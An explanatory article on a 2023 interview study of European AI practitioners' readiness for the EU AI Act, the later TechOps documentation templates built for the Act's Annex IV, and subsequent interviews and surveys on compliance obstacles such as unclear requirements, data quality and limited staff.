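# "AI Regulation Is (not) All You Need": European AI practitioners and compliance with the EU AI Act

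## The draft EU AI Act and the 2023 interview study

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, which drafts the Union's laws, proposed it in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. In June 2023, while the text was still under negotiation, Laura Lucaj, Patrick van der Smagt and Djalel Benbouzid of Volkswagen Group's Machine Learning Research Lab published *AI Regulation Is (not) All You Need*, an interview study of how ready European AI practitioners were to comply with the Act. The study's thesis is that legal requirements alone will not produce responsible AI. Its title refers to *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the type of neural network behind today's language models. The study's full text was not available for this account, which relies on the bibliographic record, the conference programme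 and later work by two of the researchers, so it omits the number of interviewees, their answers and the recommendations.

The paper appeared at FAccT, the main academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. The organisers put it in a session on auditing on the opening afternoon, with studies of police facial recognition and stereotypes in search autocompletion, and held a separate session on AI regulation and the EU AI Act two days later. The paper's place in the auditing session fits the way Lucaj and van der Smagt, two of its authors, have since used it. *TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025), which they co-wrote, offers documentation templates for the Act and describes turning "abstract legal requirements into operational solutions" as a continuing challenge. It cites the 2023 paper and three other works on the "critical need for mechanisms that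 enable adequate oversight of AI systems", and gives robust documentation as an example.

### The law as the Commission proposed it

The proposal sorted uses of AI by risk. It banned a few practices outright, including subliminal manipulation that causes harm and social scoring by public authorities. Companies could sell high-risk systems only if they met strict requirements. Some other systems, such as chatbots, carried a light transparency duty, which required that people know they were dealing with a machine. All other systems faced no new obligations. VDA's *Artificial Intelligence Law*, a page by the German car industry's association, counts these as four groups, while *The EU AI Act is a good start but falls short* (2024) merges the bottom two and counts three, a difference that has no legal effect.

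A system could be high-risk because it was used in a sensitive area listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education, policing or the assessment of consumers' creditworthiness. It could also be high-risk because of its link to a product already covered by EU safety law, such as a medical device or machinery (Annex II in the draft, Annex I in the final Act). Most duties fell on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. Organisations that use a system in their own work, which the final Act calls deployers, had fewer duties.

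Matthias Wagner studied how ready one maker of network video systems was for the Act. He lists the requirements for high-risk systems under headings that match the draft's Articles 9 to 15, along with a company-wide quality management system. Much of the dispute over readiness is about how much the wording of those articles leaves open.

| Duty in the 2021 draft | What the provider had to do | What the text left open |
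|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Find and reduce foreseeable risks throughout the system's life | How much remaining risk is acceptable |
| Data governance | Use data that are "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete" | Representative of whom, and how to meet a standard that hardly any large dataset meets |
| Technical documentation | Write a file before sale and keep it up to date | How much detail is enough |
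| Logging | Build in automatic recording of events | Which events, beyond a minimum for some biometric systems |
| Transparency | Let users interpret the output, and supply instructions | What counts as being able to interpret it |
| Human oversight | Let a person understand, override and stop the system | How that person is to notice a wrong output |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an "appropriate level" of each | The level, and the way to measure it |

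Providers use the technical documentation to show that they have met their other duties. As Lucaj and colleagues summarise Article 11 and Annex IV, it must describe the system's purpose, design, data, tests and test results, risk management, and the plan for monitoring the system once it is on the market.

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider would have to complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the requirements. An outside body would do this for some systems, such as many medical devices. For most of the uses in Annex III, the provider would do the assessment itself and sign a declaration.

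The open questions in the table were to be settled largely in harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Companies don't have to follow them, but a company that does is legally presumed to comply with the requirements they cover. The EU has regulated toys and machines this way for decades. The standards for AI did not yet exist when the paper came out. The Commission had adopted its formal request only a few weeks earlier, in May 2023.

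### Where the bill stood in June 2023

The law itself was also not settled. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, had adopted its position in December 2022, according to Arnold & Porter's *Europe AI Act Moves Forward* (2023). The European Parliament voted on its own position on 14 June 2023, two days after the paper appeared. Three-way negotiations followed. According to VDA's *The Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), the plan at the time was to adopt the law before the end of the year and have it take effect two years later. *Complying with the EU AI Act* (2023), a practitioner study from July, described the starting date as unknown.

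The three institutions disagreed about rules that a company would need to know before it could prepare. Under the Commission's text, any system for a use listed in Annex III was high-risk. The Council wanted to exempt systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. Parliament wanted to count only those that posed a significant risk of harm. So a tool that helps a recruiter sort applications might be subject to the full set of duties under one text and exempt from them under another. Parliament also lengthened the list of bans and added duties for foundation models (the large general models behind products like ChatGPT), which the 2021 proposal had not mentioned.

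The text also grew from the proposal's 85 articles. In *AI Act for the Working Programmer*, Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues (2024) count 113 articles in the final Act, along with 180 recitals and 13 annexes. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), obligations originally due on 2 August 2026 are now due in December 2027 and August 2028.

### The tools that practitioners had

The paper's reference list covers the main practices an engineer in 2023 could have used to meet duties like these: toolkits for fairness and explainability, datasheets and model cards, internal audits, red-teaming and cooperation between firms. It also covers "audit washing". The list is evidence of what Lucaj, van der Smagt and Benbouzid read, but not of what their interviewees said. It is still useful because each practice fills part of the gap between a legal requirement and a working system, and each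 has known weaknesses.

Fairness toolkits are software libraries that compare how a model treats different groups. If a recruitment system, which would be high-risk under Annex III, shortlists 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, a toolkit will report a ten-point gap in selection rates. But if those 30 men and 20 women were the only qualified applicants, the system made no mistakes, and a second measure in the same toolkit, which compares error rates, will show no gap. Both results are correct, so someone still has to decide which measure matters and how large a gap is tolerable. The draft Act gave no threshold for either measure.

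Explainability tools have a similar limit. A common type estimates how much each input, such as income or length of employment, pushed a particular output up or down. These estimates seem suited to the duty to let users interpret a system's output, but they help only people who read them correctly. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, a review of 161 studies of people who build AI in industry, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) report that studies have repeatedly found practitioners misreading or mistrusting such analyses. The review does not cite the 2023 paper, so its evidence on the same questions does not depend on the Volkswagen interviews.

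A datasheet uses set questions to document why a dataset was made, what it contains, how it was collected and who maintains it. A model card documents a trained model's intended use, performance and limitations. Both come close to meeting Annex IV, although Lucaj and colleagues argue that neither covers all of its requirements. The harder problem in 2023 was that many teams documented very little. Deng and colleagues reviewed studies published up to 2022 and found that such documentation was often missing because organisations saw little need for it and gave staff no reason to produce it. In one field study they describe, a team had not recorded how it chose its input variables and measures of success, and people later had trouble explaining the model's outputs.

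A company trying to comply can write a missing manual late, but it cannot easily reconstruct why a team discarded certain data three years earlier if nobody noted the reason and the people involved have left.

In an internal audit, people inside the company who did not build the system examine it and the records of its development before release. In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and try to make the system fail. Both require staff with the time and skill to do them and the authority to delay a launch. The early studies in the review suggest that such authority was rare. Many participants had never tested a system for fairness. Where testing happened, it often followed a public scandal or depended on one committed employee. One organisation's instruction was to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities". Practice was more regular in the studies from 2023 onwards.

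"Audit washing" is the use of an audit to improve a system's reputation without examining the system closely. It is a reasonable concern about the draft Act because most providers of Annex III systems would assess themselves against requirements that nobody had yet turned into measurable criteria. A provider could complete every step in good faith and still learn little about whether its system was safe to use.

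The literature on cooperation between firms starts from competition. A company that holds back a product for three months of testing may lose customers to a rival that skips the testing. All of them would be better off if each could rely on the others to test, but none wants to go first. A law can solve this problem by binding every company at once, but only to the extent that its requirements are definite. Where the law requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, the company whose interpretation of "appropriate" costs the least to meet keeps its advantage until a standard, a regulator or a court rules that interpretation out.

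### How well the argument holds up

Together, these points support the paper's thesis, whether or not the paper presents them in this order. The Act states its goals in general terms, so somebody has to translate each one into things that an engineer can measure and record. Some of the tools for this exist, but they leave the important choices to the user, and the organisations that would use them often lack the people or the incentive. Checking a system against vague criteria will not reliably reveal a failure to meet the Act's goals. A company that wants to obey a binding law could therefore still end up with a system that does not serve the law's purpose.

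The best support for the thesis comes from fields that were already regulated. Deng and colleagues describe a small group of studies in finance, human resources and healthcare, where privacy and anti-discrimination rules were in force. Companies there often made fairness testing a formal requirement to signal commitment, but they rarely gave it systematic support or assigned people with the expertise to do it, and the testing stayed improvised.

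The same review also contains evidence that law has a substantial effect. Studies of European practitioners consistently find higher awareness of responsible AI than studies elsewhere, and participants often attribute it to EU rules, above all the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. Privacy came first in all four surveys that asked practitioners to rank their concerns, probably partly because it has the most developed legislation behind it. Awareness is not the same as skill, as the review points out, but these findings suggest that the title should not be read as a reason to regulate less. If companies take most seriously what the law already covers, extending it to other concerns should help.

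One might also object that the thesis is too easy, since hardly anyone believed that passing the Act would be enough. The Commission's own design relied on standards and provided for "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies could try out systems under a regulator's supervision. The dispute is over what else practitioners need most. If they mainly lacked definite criteria, their trouble in 2023 was temporary, and finished standards should resolve most of it. If they lacked staff, training, records and backing from management, a 200-page standard might only add to their work. These explanations can be tested against what happens once the text is final.

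Interviews can provide only some of the evidence needed to decide between them. Suppose, for illustration, that an obstacle troubles one practitioner in ten and that a researcher interviews twenty practitioners picked at random. The chance that at least one of them has met the obstacle is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Twenty interviews are therefore quite good for discovering what kinds of obstacle exist, but poor for measuring how common each one is. If ten of the twenty report a problem, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between 27% and 73%. Real interviewees are also not picked at random. People who agree to talk about responsible AI have probably thought about it more than their colleagues, so a study of this kind may well make an industry look better prepared than it is.

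In early 2023 the Act was still a draft, so a practitioner who told an interviewer that the company had done nothing about it might have been describing either neglect or a sensible decision to wait until the EU had settled which systems the law would cover. Both would sound like a lack of readiness, but only neglect is a reason to think that the company would also fail to act on a finished law.

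The authors' employer, Volkswagen, had a direct interest in the outcome. The car industry's association, VDA, saw a "considerable need for changes" in the draft of June 2023 and argued that not every AI application in and around a vehicle should count as high-risk. A year later, Volkswagen registered its own aims with the German parliament. According to the Bundestag Lobbyregister's *Umsetzung der "EU AI-ACT" Verordnung zur Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2024), the company wanted vehicles to stay under sector-specific rules and the administrative burden to be proportionate. The Commission's proposal had already partly met the first aim by leaving AI in vehicles largely to vehicle-approval law. The Act would still apply directly to other parts of a carmaker's business, for example when it uses software to screen job applicants or when its bank scores borrowers.

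None of this shows that the employer shaped the paper. A company hoping for lighter rules might welcome a headline that regulation is not enough, but Lucaj and van der Smagt have since concluded from the work that companies should document their systems far more thoroughly than most do, which such a company would have less reason to welcome. If there was any distortion, it more likely came from the interviews. People are careful about admitting compliance gaps to a researcher from another company, and perhaps even more careful with a colleague from their own.

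## Technical documentation: templates built for the AI Act

Lucaj and van der Smagt later recommended fuller documentation, which is also one of the Act's main legal duties. In *TechOps*, Lucaj and colleagues turn that duty into forms that a development team can fill in. The paper is a practical test of the 2023 argument. If practitioners mainly lacked a translation of the law into engineering terms, good forms should remove much of their difficulty.

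### What the provider must write down

According to the European Commission's *Article 11* page, providers of high-risk systems must write technical documentation before sale and keep it up to date. The documentation must show that the system meets the high-risk requirements and give national authorities and notified bodies (outside organisations that carry out some conformity assessments) the information they need to check this for themselves. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents in nine items. The right-hand column below shows which of the three TechOps templates, for data, models and applications, has fields for each item.

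| Annex IV item | What the provider must record | TechOps template |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General description | Purpose, version, hardware, connected software, user interface, instructions | Mainly application |
| 2. Components and development | Design choices and the reasons for them, architecture, training data, human oversight, tests, cybersecurity | All three |
| 3. Monitoring and control | Capabilities, limits, accuracy for particular groups, foreseeable harms | All three |
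| 4. Performance metrics | Why the chosen metrics suit the system | Model |
| 5. Risk management | The process that Article 9 requires | All three |
| 6. Changes | What the provider altered over the system's life | All three |
| 7. Standards | Harmonised standards applied, or the provider's own solutions | All three |
| 8. Declaration | A copy of the EU declaration of conformity | Application |
| 9. Post-market monitoring | The plan for checking performance after sale | Data and application |

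Item 2 is the longest and the hardest to complete late. The provider must explain the reasoning and assumptions behind its key design choices, what the system optimises for, and any trade-offs it made to meet the Act's requirements. It must keep the test logs, and the people responsible must date and sign every test report.

Item 4 applies to the choice of fairness measures. For example, a provider that compares selection rates rather than error rates in a recruitment system has to write down why that measure is appropriate.

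### Why the earlier formats fall short

Annex IV uses the word "datasheets" for its data requirements. But a datasheet describes only a dataset and a model card only a model, so neither covers what happens once a company connects the model to cameras, other models and a person who may ignore its alerts.

Two newer formats address the Act directly. Use Case Cards record a system's intended purpose and the people with a stake in it, and AI Cards give a high-level account of its technical features and risk management. Lucaj and colleagues argue that these and other existing formats lack the detail the Act demands on how a system interacts with other systems, which software versions it runs, how the company deploys it and how people oversee it. They also find that none covers a system from design to monitoring after sale.

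This criticism is fair for each format on its own, but a company that filled in a datasheet for every dataset, a model card for every model and an AI Card for the whole system would already have much of what Annex IV requires. TechOps is close to that combination, with missing fields added. Its *Application Documentation Template* also lists the relevant articles of the Act beside many of the headings. *AIDOC-AP*, by Neumaier, Dam and Kovac, instead proposes a machine-readable format for the same documentation.

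### Three linked files

Each template is for the team that has the information to fill it in. The data team records where a dataset came from, how the team cleaned and labelled it, who may use it and when to delete it. The model team records the architecture, the training settings, the test results, any bias it found and tried to correct, and the trade-offs involved in correcting it. The application team describes the finished product, including its risk class under the Act, the infrastructure it runs on, its known risks and the people who supervise it.

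The application file should link to the files for its models and datasets, so that each fact needs to appear in only one place. Links in the other direction are optional. A dataset's owners often cannot know who will use it later, so they state suitable and unsuitable uses, and later users can add themselves to a list of known users.

Separate files could also help when a system gets a new provider. If someone turns another company's system into a high-risk one, the 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), requires the original company to give the new provider documentation, unless it had clearly ruled out that change. The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on what information they will provide.

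Lucaj and colleagues want teams to save a new version of a file whenever a model changes and leave the old one as it was. If a system missed a hazard in March and its developers retrained it in April, an investigator needs the description, data and test results of the March version. Teams can do this with Git, the version-control software that most programmers already use, which also shows who changed what. Links in the file also need to point to fixed versions. If the March file links to a web page with the latest test scores, the investigator will find April's results there.

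### A construction-site system from start to finish

The TechOps paper's abstract describes its application example as a system "deployed for construction site safety", but the completed template, *SafeSiteAI Application Documentation*, calls the system "fictional". The example therefore shows how to use the template, not whether a real company could gather the required information.

The file begins with the system's purpose. Cameras and sensors monitor a building site for workers without helmets or vests, people entering danger zones, and hazards such as falling debris, and the system alerts supervisors. Customers may not use it to score workers' productivity.

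The file then lists the risk class as "High" and cites Article 6(1). That provision covers AI that is a product under EU product law, or a safety component of one, when the law requires an outside body to assess the product. The file does not name a product or a law. It also does not address the employment category in Annex III, which includes some systems that monitor workers' behaviour. Either route would make the system high-risk, but the two can lead to different assessment procedures, so a real provider would have to determine which applies.

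The system needs stable camera angles and calibrated sensors. It attaches a confidence score to each alert and is less accurate in poor light or bad weather.

The list of components shows how useful linked files can be. SafeSiteAI uses a neural network called ALiSNet to mask workers' identities and pick out their protective equipment. According to TechOps' linked *ALiSNet Model Documentation*, the developers trained the network for a very narrow range of arm and leg positions, whereas construction workers bend, climb and sometimes fall. The developers also advise against using it as a general tool for separating people from backgrounds. The skin-tone dataset that SafeSiteAI uses for testing is a poor match too, because it consists of photos of online shoppers. In a real project these would be serious findings. The separate files make them easy to discover, but the application team can fill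 in every field of its own template without noticing them.

Under risk management, the example file lists missed hazards and privacy violations, with countermeasures such as varied test data, masked identities and a manual override. The blank template calls for the likelihood and severity of each risk, but the example omits both. For human oversight, a person must validate the alerts, which can catch false alarms but not missed hazards, because those produce no alert.

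The accuracy and robustness fields contain no figures, only a link to the latest scores in a model registry, so freezing the file does not preserve the scores. The developers also retrain the system every three months. Annex IV requires a detailed description of the changes the provider has planned in advance and of how the system will stay compliant, but the mapping published by Lucaj and colleagues does not assign this requirement to any of the three templates.

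The file ends with a declaration of conformity and a list of general standards for risk management, information security and functional safety, none of which was written for the AI Act. If the provider applied no harmonised standards, item 7 would oblige it to describe in detail how it met the Act's requirements. The example has no such description.

### Two real files from a fashion retailer

The other two examples come from the online retailer Zalando. For the dataset in TechOps' *Skin Tones Data Documentation*, four employees labelled skin tone in about 1,000 customer photos on a five-step scale so that developers could check whether body-measuring software works equally well for everyone. Most of the people in the photos have light skin, so developers can learn less about how the software performs for customers with dark skin. The labels are also uncertain, as all four labellers agreed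 on only 12% of the 59 photos in a trial round. The file includes all this information, but its fields on how long to keep the data and how to delete them still read "TBD" (to be determined).

ALiSNet runs on the customer's phone and draws the silhouette from which Zalando estimates body measurements. It scores 97.6 out of 100 on a measure of how closely its silhouettes overlap with correct ones. Lucaj and colleagues write that readers of the file can easily find a statistically significant difference in performance between body shapes, though even for the shapes with the worst results, the average error was smaller than when a trained person took the measurements. But according to the online file, an October 2022 assessment found no relevant discrepancies, and the full results are in a separate paper. Both statements may be true, since a significant difference can be too small to matter.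 Small errors can grow in later steps, so the paper advises testing the whole system for body shape, but a developer who read only the file would miss this advice.

Neither file tracks the current version of its data or model, although versioning is central to the paper's method. Both also classify the Zalando applications they list as limited-risk, so Annex IV does not apply to those applications. The paper thus tries its templates on two real components, but its only high-risk example is an invented system.

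### What users found difficult

Lucaj and colleagues interviewed 15 people and revised the templates in three rounds. Nine were researchers, including two academic lawyers. The others were two senior developers, a data scientist in finance, a project manager in banking, a manager and a team lead. The published list of participants includes no auditors or staff from regulators, who would have to judge the finished files.

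The paper reports that none of the 13 participants without a legal background knew what the Act required them to document. The two from banking and finance were still more aware than people in startups of the value of starting early. This fits the idea that regulated industries have a head start, but two people are weak evidence for it.

Eight participants worried about entering the same information in several files, so the researchers colour-coded the fields in the application template that teams should fill in from the other two templates. Two participants did not see why they should record hyperparameters, the settings a team chooses before training. The first revision added explanations and examples. In lending, for instance, a team that tunes a model only for overall predictive performance may refuse more applicants from marginalised groups whose profiles resemble those of people rejected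 in the past.

Some participants feared revealing trade secrets or could not describe work they had not done themselves, such as a supplier's data processing. The second revision explained how much to disclose, for example the model's type and architecture but not the fine-tuning strategy. The third revision placed each legal requirement next to the corresponding technical work and clarified who should document what.

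Seven participants found the templates overwhelming for someone who handles only one task, and better wording cannot fix this remaining complaint. According to the paper, developers will mostly record only what software can collect while they write code. The researchers designed the templates so that companies can automate them, but each company would have to set this up for its own tools and uses. Five of the seven also found TechOps easier to follow than other templates, which suggests that the amount of work troubled them more than understanding the forms. This supports the view that practitioners lack time and staff as well as clear criteria. However, the evidence is only opinion, and the paper does not report how long anyone took to complete a file or whether an independent assessor would have accepted one.

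### What a complete file can establish

The technical documentation is evidence for a conformity assessment, but most providers of Annex III systems assess themselves, so an outsider might not read a mistaken file until something goes wrong. According to the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*, the national authorities that enforce the Act can obtain datasets and source code as well as documentation.

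Accurate documentation of a compliant system does not prove that the system is safe. According to the European Commission's *Article 82* page, if an authority finds that a high-risk system complies with the Act but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the authority must require corrective measures. A system that complies with the AI Act must also satisfy other laws, such as privacy and employment law for cameras on a building site.

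The templates cannot supply the thresholds that the Act leaves out, either. Lucaj and colleagues describe the templates as translating fairness and data governance into "measurable criteria", but the provider still has to choose the thresholds, and the application template only records which ones the system met.

The researchers acknowledge that their templates are unlikely to cover every practice in every industry, and that such thorough documentation takes time and may be hard to sustain. They encourage organisations to adapt the templates. Article 11 also lets small companies, whose lack of resources the paper stresses, provide the Annex IV information in simplified form, and the 2026 amendment extends this option to somewhat larger firms. Companies that choose it must use the Commission's form, so a TechOps file could only help them prepare.

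## What later interviews and surveys of practitioners found

Since June 2023, researchers have repeatedly asked European practitioners how they are coping with the Act, mostly in small interview studies. The earliest studies were done before the Act came into force. *Complying with the EU AI Act* turned questionnaire answers about the draft into compliance scores, and Koh, Grosse and Apruzzese asked companies about the coming law for *Voices from the Frontline* (2024). For *Solutions & Challenges of AI Practitioners in AI Act Compliance* (2025), Lawo, Neifer and colleagues spoke to experts in the summer when the Act came into force.

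McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed people in Ireland and the UK for *Trust and Transparency in AI*. For *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*, Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) questioned companies and civil society groups on behalf of the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. *"Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do"* by Wang and Groth (2026) focuses on data quality. The latest survey is in *From Obligation to Specification* by Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues (2026).

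| Study | Date | Sample and method | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Complying with the EU AI Act* | July 2023 | 15 organisations, questionnaire | Average score 57%, lowest (47%) on technical documentation |
| *Voices from the Frontline* | Published 2024 | 21 companies, interviews | Positive about the Act, but short of staff and information |
| Lawo and colleagues | July–August 2024 | 7 experts in Germany, interviews | Terms and risk classes unclear, first workarounds in use |
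| McCormack and colleagues | Published 2025 | 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK, interviews | 11 missed AI standards, 10 wanted clearer responsibility |
| Hacker and colleagues | September–October 2025 | 15 interviews and a 15-person workshop | Support for the aims, trouble with overlapping laws and paperwork |
| Wang and Groth | April–December 2025 | 14 practitioners in the EU, interviews | Teams reconstruct evidence about their data by hand |
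| Lai and colleagues | Early 2026 | 15 respondents, survey, after 10 interviews | One organisation with fully implemented and monitored requirements |

### What samples like these can bear

Most of these researchers found participants through their own networks, at events or on social media, which favours people already interested in the Act. The samples are also narrow. All seven experts in Lawo and colleagues' study were men living in Germany. Nine of the 15 people in the 2026 survey worked in research or consulting, and McCormack and colleagues interviewed no machine-learning engineers.

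Nearly all the evidence is also self-reported. The companies in the Bertelsmann study, several of which are named, gave their interviews shortly before the Commission proposed to amend the Act, which was a good time to stress its costs. The German AI Association, an industry body, supported the study.

Trends are especially hard to establish because none of the seven studies followed up with the same people, so any sign that an obstacle has eased or persisted comes from comparing different groups.

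### How far organisations had got by early 2026

Lai and colleagues ran their survey for about two weeks, ending on 11 March 2026. Of the 15 respondents, 14 called the Act at least "rather important" for their organisation or projects. Four said their organisation was systematically monitoring developments, and six said it was experimenting with measures or adapting its processes. Only one reported internal requirements that were fully implemented and monitored. Others said their organisation had not started, or did not know its status.

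Even in a random sample, one organisation out of 15 would be consistent with a true share anywhere from under 1% to about 32%. The figure therefore supports only the claim that most organisations had not finished. Some may have had little to finish, since only five respondents worked in high-risk contexts and the high-risk duties did not apply yet.

Those five, for whom readiness matters most, reported less of it, scoring 40 on a 100-point index against 60 for the others. Their organisations may have been further behind. People who work on high-risk systems may also know better how much the law requires, and so judge themselves more harshly. Lai and colleagues did not validate the index and advise against concluding much from such small groups.

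These results are not comparable with the 57% from 2023, so they don't show that companies had gone backwards. The older questionnaire gave points for habits such as measuring a model's risks in every project, which a careful team might have had without reading the draft. It also left out logging, robustness and cybersecurity to save respondents' time.

### Unclear requirements

Practitioners are still uncertain about what the law requires, though their questions have changed somewhat. In 2023 they wanted to know what counted as high-risk AI, whether an outside audit was compulsory and whether someone had to monitor a model full-time. A year later, one expert whom Lawo and colleagues interviewed was still unsure whether human oversight was "a 24/7 job" or meant someone looking at a report on Mondays.

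By autumn 2025, companies were asking more about how the Act fits with other laws. The online bank N26 told Hacker and colleagues that the Act's conformity assessment overlapped by roughly 90% with German rules on risk management in banks. BMW said that the Act's definition of a "safety component" was broader than the one in vehicle-approval law and would need further interpretation. These concerns come from companies that have studied the text, but they still matter, because describing the same process twice for two authorities costs a bank money without making it any safer. Another interviewee was still unsure about something more basic, whether a product was prohibited, high-risk or low-risk.

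In Ireland and the UK, 11 of the 15 people McCormack and colleagues interviewed complained that standards for trustworthy AI were missing, and five were confused about the Act's specific impact. This fits the view that companies mainly lack definite criteria. However, the harmonised standards were still unfinished at the time, so the studies cannot show how much of the difficulty would remain once companies have them.

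### Legal and technical skills

Practitioners' awareness has grown more than their skill. In 2023, many organisations had nobody trained to work out which requirements applied to them, and many struggled to train employees on bias in data and models. In the 2026 survey, about two-fifths of respondents felt confident about the Act, while about a third rated their knowledge as low. The practitioners Wang and Groth interviewed treated the GDPR as a routine part of their work but knew the AI Act much less consistently. People in banking and finance knew the rules best.

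Companies can partly make up for missing legal knowledge. Lawo and colleagues found them using flowcharts to check whether the Act covered a process, estimating a product's risk class during design, and considering outside auditors. Missing technical skill is harder to make up for. More than 120 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed report that even people with responsible-AI tasks often lack the expertise for them. In one of these studies, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked results that made the model look fair.

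### Data quality

Data problems have persisted, and recent studies show that the hardest part is often proving where data came from and what happened to them. Wang and Groth describe one team collecting and preparing data without knowing what matters to the model, while another trains the model without knowing who checked the data. Their software records that somebody added a variable, but not why, or whether the law allows that use. A data scientist at a large bank joked that retracing one dataset's history would mean having to "chase down five different teams and seven different tools".

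The researchers also asked participants to prepare for a hypothetical audit. Many said they would struggle to produce the full documentation the law requires. One engineer could show only "what we tested last month". None of the organisations had a single set of bias-testing tools that would meet the Act's data requirements, and they commonly relied on improvised scripts.

In the 2026 survey, nine of the 15 respondents named cost and effort as barriers, seven named poor labelling, seven named gaps in the coverage of particular groups, and five named difficulty accessing data inside their own organisation. Some companies have plenty of customer data but cannot freely reuse them for testing, because customers have not consented or contracts forbid it.

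Privacy law makes testing for bias especially difficult. To find out whether a recruitment system disadvantages an ethnic group, a company may need to know applicants' ethnicity, which the GDPR treats as specially protected data. In the Bertelsmann study, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, called this a "compliance dilemma" and said that such firms might be unable to prove that they meet the rules on bias even if they want to.

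### Responsibility inside firms and between them

Ten of McCormack and colleagues' 15 interviewees wanted clearer lines of responsibility, and ten described departments that worked in isolation. A data analyst at a transport company told Wang and Groth that the data team believed the legal department reviewed certain procedures, while the legal department believed the data team controlled them. An interviewee from an audit firm said that after the lawyers had approved a design, developers felt "free to do whatever we want" until the next major review. That attitude is hard to reconcile with the AI Act's requirement to manage risk throughout a system's life.

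There are signs of improvement, mainly in organisations large enough to create new roles. Three of McCormack and colleagues' interviewees mentioned AI councils or steering committees, and Lawo and colleagues' experts described dedicated compliance roles as one solution.

Dividing responsibility between companies has become harder. Many firms now build on general-purpose models that someone else has trained, and some fine-tune them, which means training them further on their own data. A firm that fine-tunes a model beyond a certain amount takes on legal duties as a model provider. BMW told Hacker and colleagues that only the original developer can fulfil some of these duties, such as having a strategy for complying with copyright law. The Commission's 2021 draft had no rules for general-purpose models, so practitioners could hardly have raised the problem in this form at the time. Ten of the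 15 people in Ireland and the UK said they had to take other companies' compliance on trust.

### Staff, time and money

A lack of resources is the most consistent finding across the studies. In 2023, organisations with up to 50 employees had lower compliance scores than larger ones, but years of experience with AI made no difference. The companies in *Voices from the Frontline* needed more personnel. In Deng and colleagues' review, more than 120 studies report that companies often give responsible-AI work lower priority than other AI development.

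The 2026 survey suggests that the burden may be small. Seven of the 15 respondents spent less than ten hours a month on mapping and checking legal obligations, including those under the GDPR. Some expected an increase of 20–49%, or of 50%, once the Act fully applied. With a 50% increase, someone who now spends nine hours a month would spend 13.5, which is less than two working days.

But the hours probably reflect what employers allow more than what the law requires. Respondents to the same survey said daily delivery pressure left them too little capacity, and interviewees said people worked on the Act when they could. The bank data scientist in Wang and Groth's study spent weeks every year on a 200-page report that explained the technical work in plain language. Small companies have nobody to spare for such work. The head of Zana Technologies, a health technology firm, told Hacker and colleagues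 that a start-up with a high-risk device must hire a regulatory officer "from day one", alongside its chief technology officer.

In 2024, a product manager predicted to Lawo and colleagues that companies would ignore the Act as long as nobody checked. A year later, Hacker and colleagues reported that some were deliberately postponing full compliance until the authorities were ready. A manager at Empion, an HR company, complained that complying early put firms at a disadvantage while others did nothing. She was talking about other companies, so her remark is weak evidence of how many behave this way. But firms do have an incentive to wait, because a law removes the advantage of cutting corners only if somebody enforces it. A lawyer at the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil rights organisation, had little sympathy for industry complaints about delay because he thought companies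 had helped to cause it.

### What has improved

Deng and colleagues provide the best evidence of progress, since their review covers research from 2019 to August 2025. In the early studies, practitioners often first saw a fairness toolkit when a researcher showed them one. Since 2023, many have reported using them in their daily work and adapting them to their own products. More companies now have internal policies, review boards and specialised staff. At some companies, good documentation counts towards an employee's performance targets.

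Most of these comparisons also involve different people at different times. An exception is a study that interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, who saw a general shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. The AI Act cannot fully explain this shift. Of the 161 reviewed studies, about 80% include participants from the United States, and only 62 include anyone from the UK or the rest of Europe.

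Although there are now more tools and procedures, more than 100 studies in the review find them too abstract or too general for the systems people are building. One of these studies, a 2024 survey of over 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe, found that organisations still struggled to apply published guidelines. Its sample was far larger than any in the table. Deng and colleagues also warn of "symbolic compliance", citing American employers that responded to anti-discrimination law with new procedures. Courts accepted these procedures as evidence of diligence even where practices stayed the same.

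### One start-up tries to put the Act into practice

Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, went beyond interviews and followed one company's attempt to turn the Act's requirements into ordinary development work. The company makes software that trains and supports industrial workers, and has about ten people in development and related roles. Jarvers, its AI governance officer, extracted 14 requirements from the Act. In November 2025, eight colleagues spent 90 minutes, the most time management would allow, working out how to meet them.

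The team charted each requirement by expected benefit and effort. Logging scored well because the developers already wanted a record of what their AI system had done when a customer reported an error. They installed one open-source tool both to meet the requirement and to look into such errors. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI took almost no work, since a check showed that the product already did so.

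Technical documentation, risk management and data governance ended up in a corner labelled "Money Pit", for work that takes much effort and brings little benefit. The developers called the value of documentation beyond compliance "negligible" and thought it served auditors and regulators rather than users or themselves. Documentation was also the weak point in the 2023 questionnaire, where it received the lowest score, although the two studies measured different things.

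The workshop changed some minds. One participant came to see governance less as a "necessary evil", and the company turned the results into a 12-month plan with tasks in its normal project software. Yet seven of the eight participants still agreed afterwards that governance competed with product improvements for time and resources. The case was also favourable, because the company already held two certificates for its management of information security and AI, none of its products was high-risk, and the participants gave their opinions to a colleague whose job was to promote governance. The published follow-up covered eight weeks, which is too short to show whether the enthusiasm lasted.

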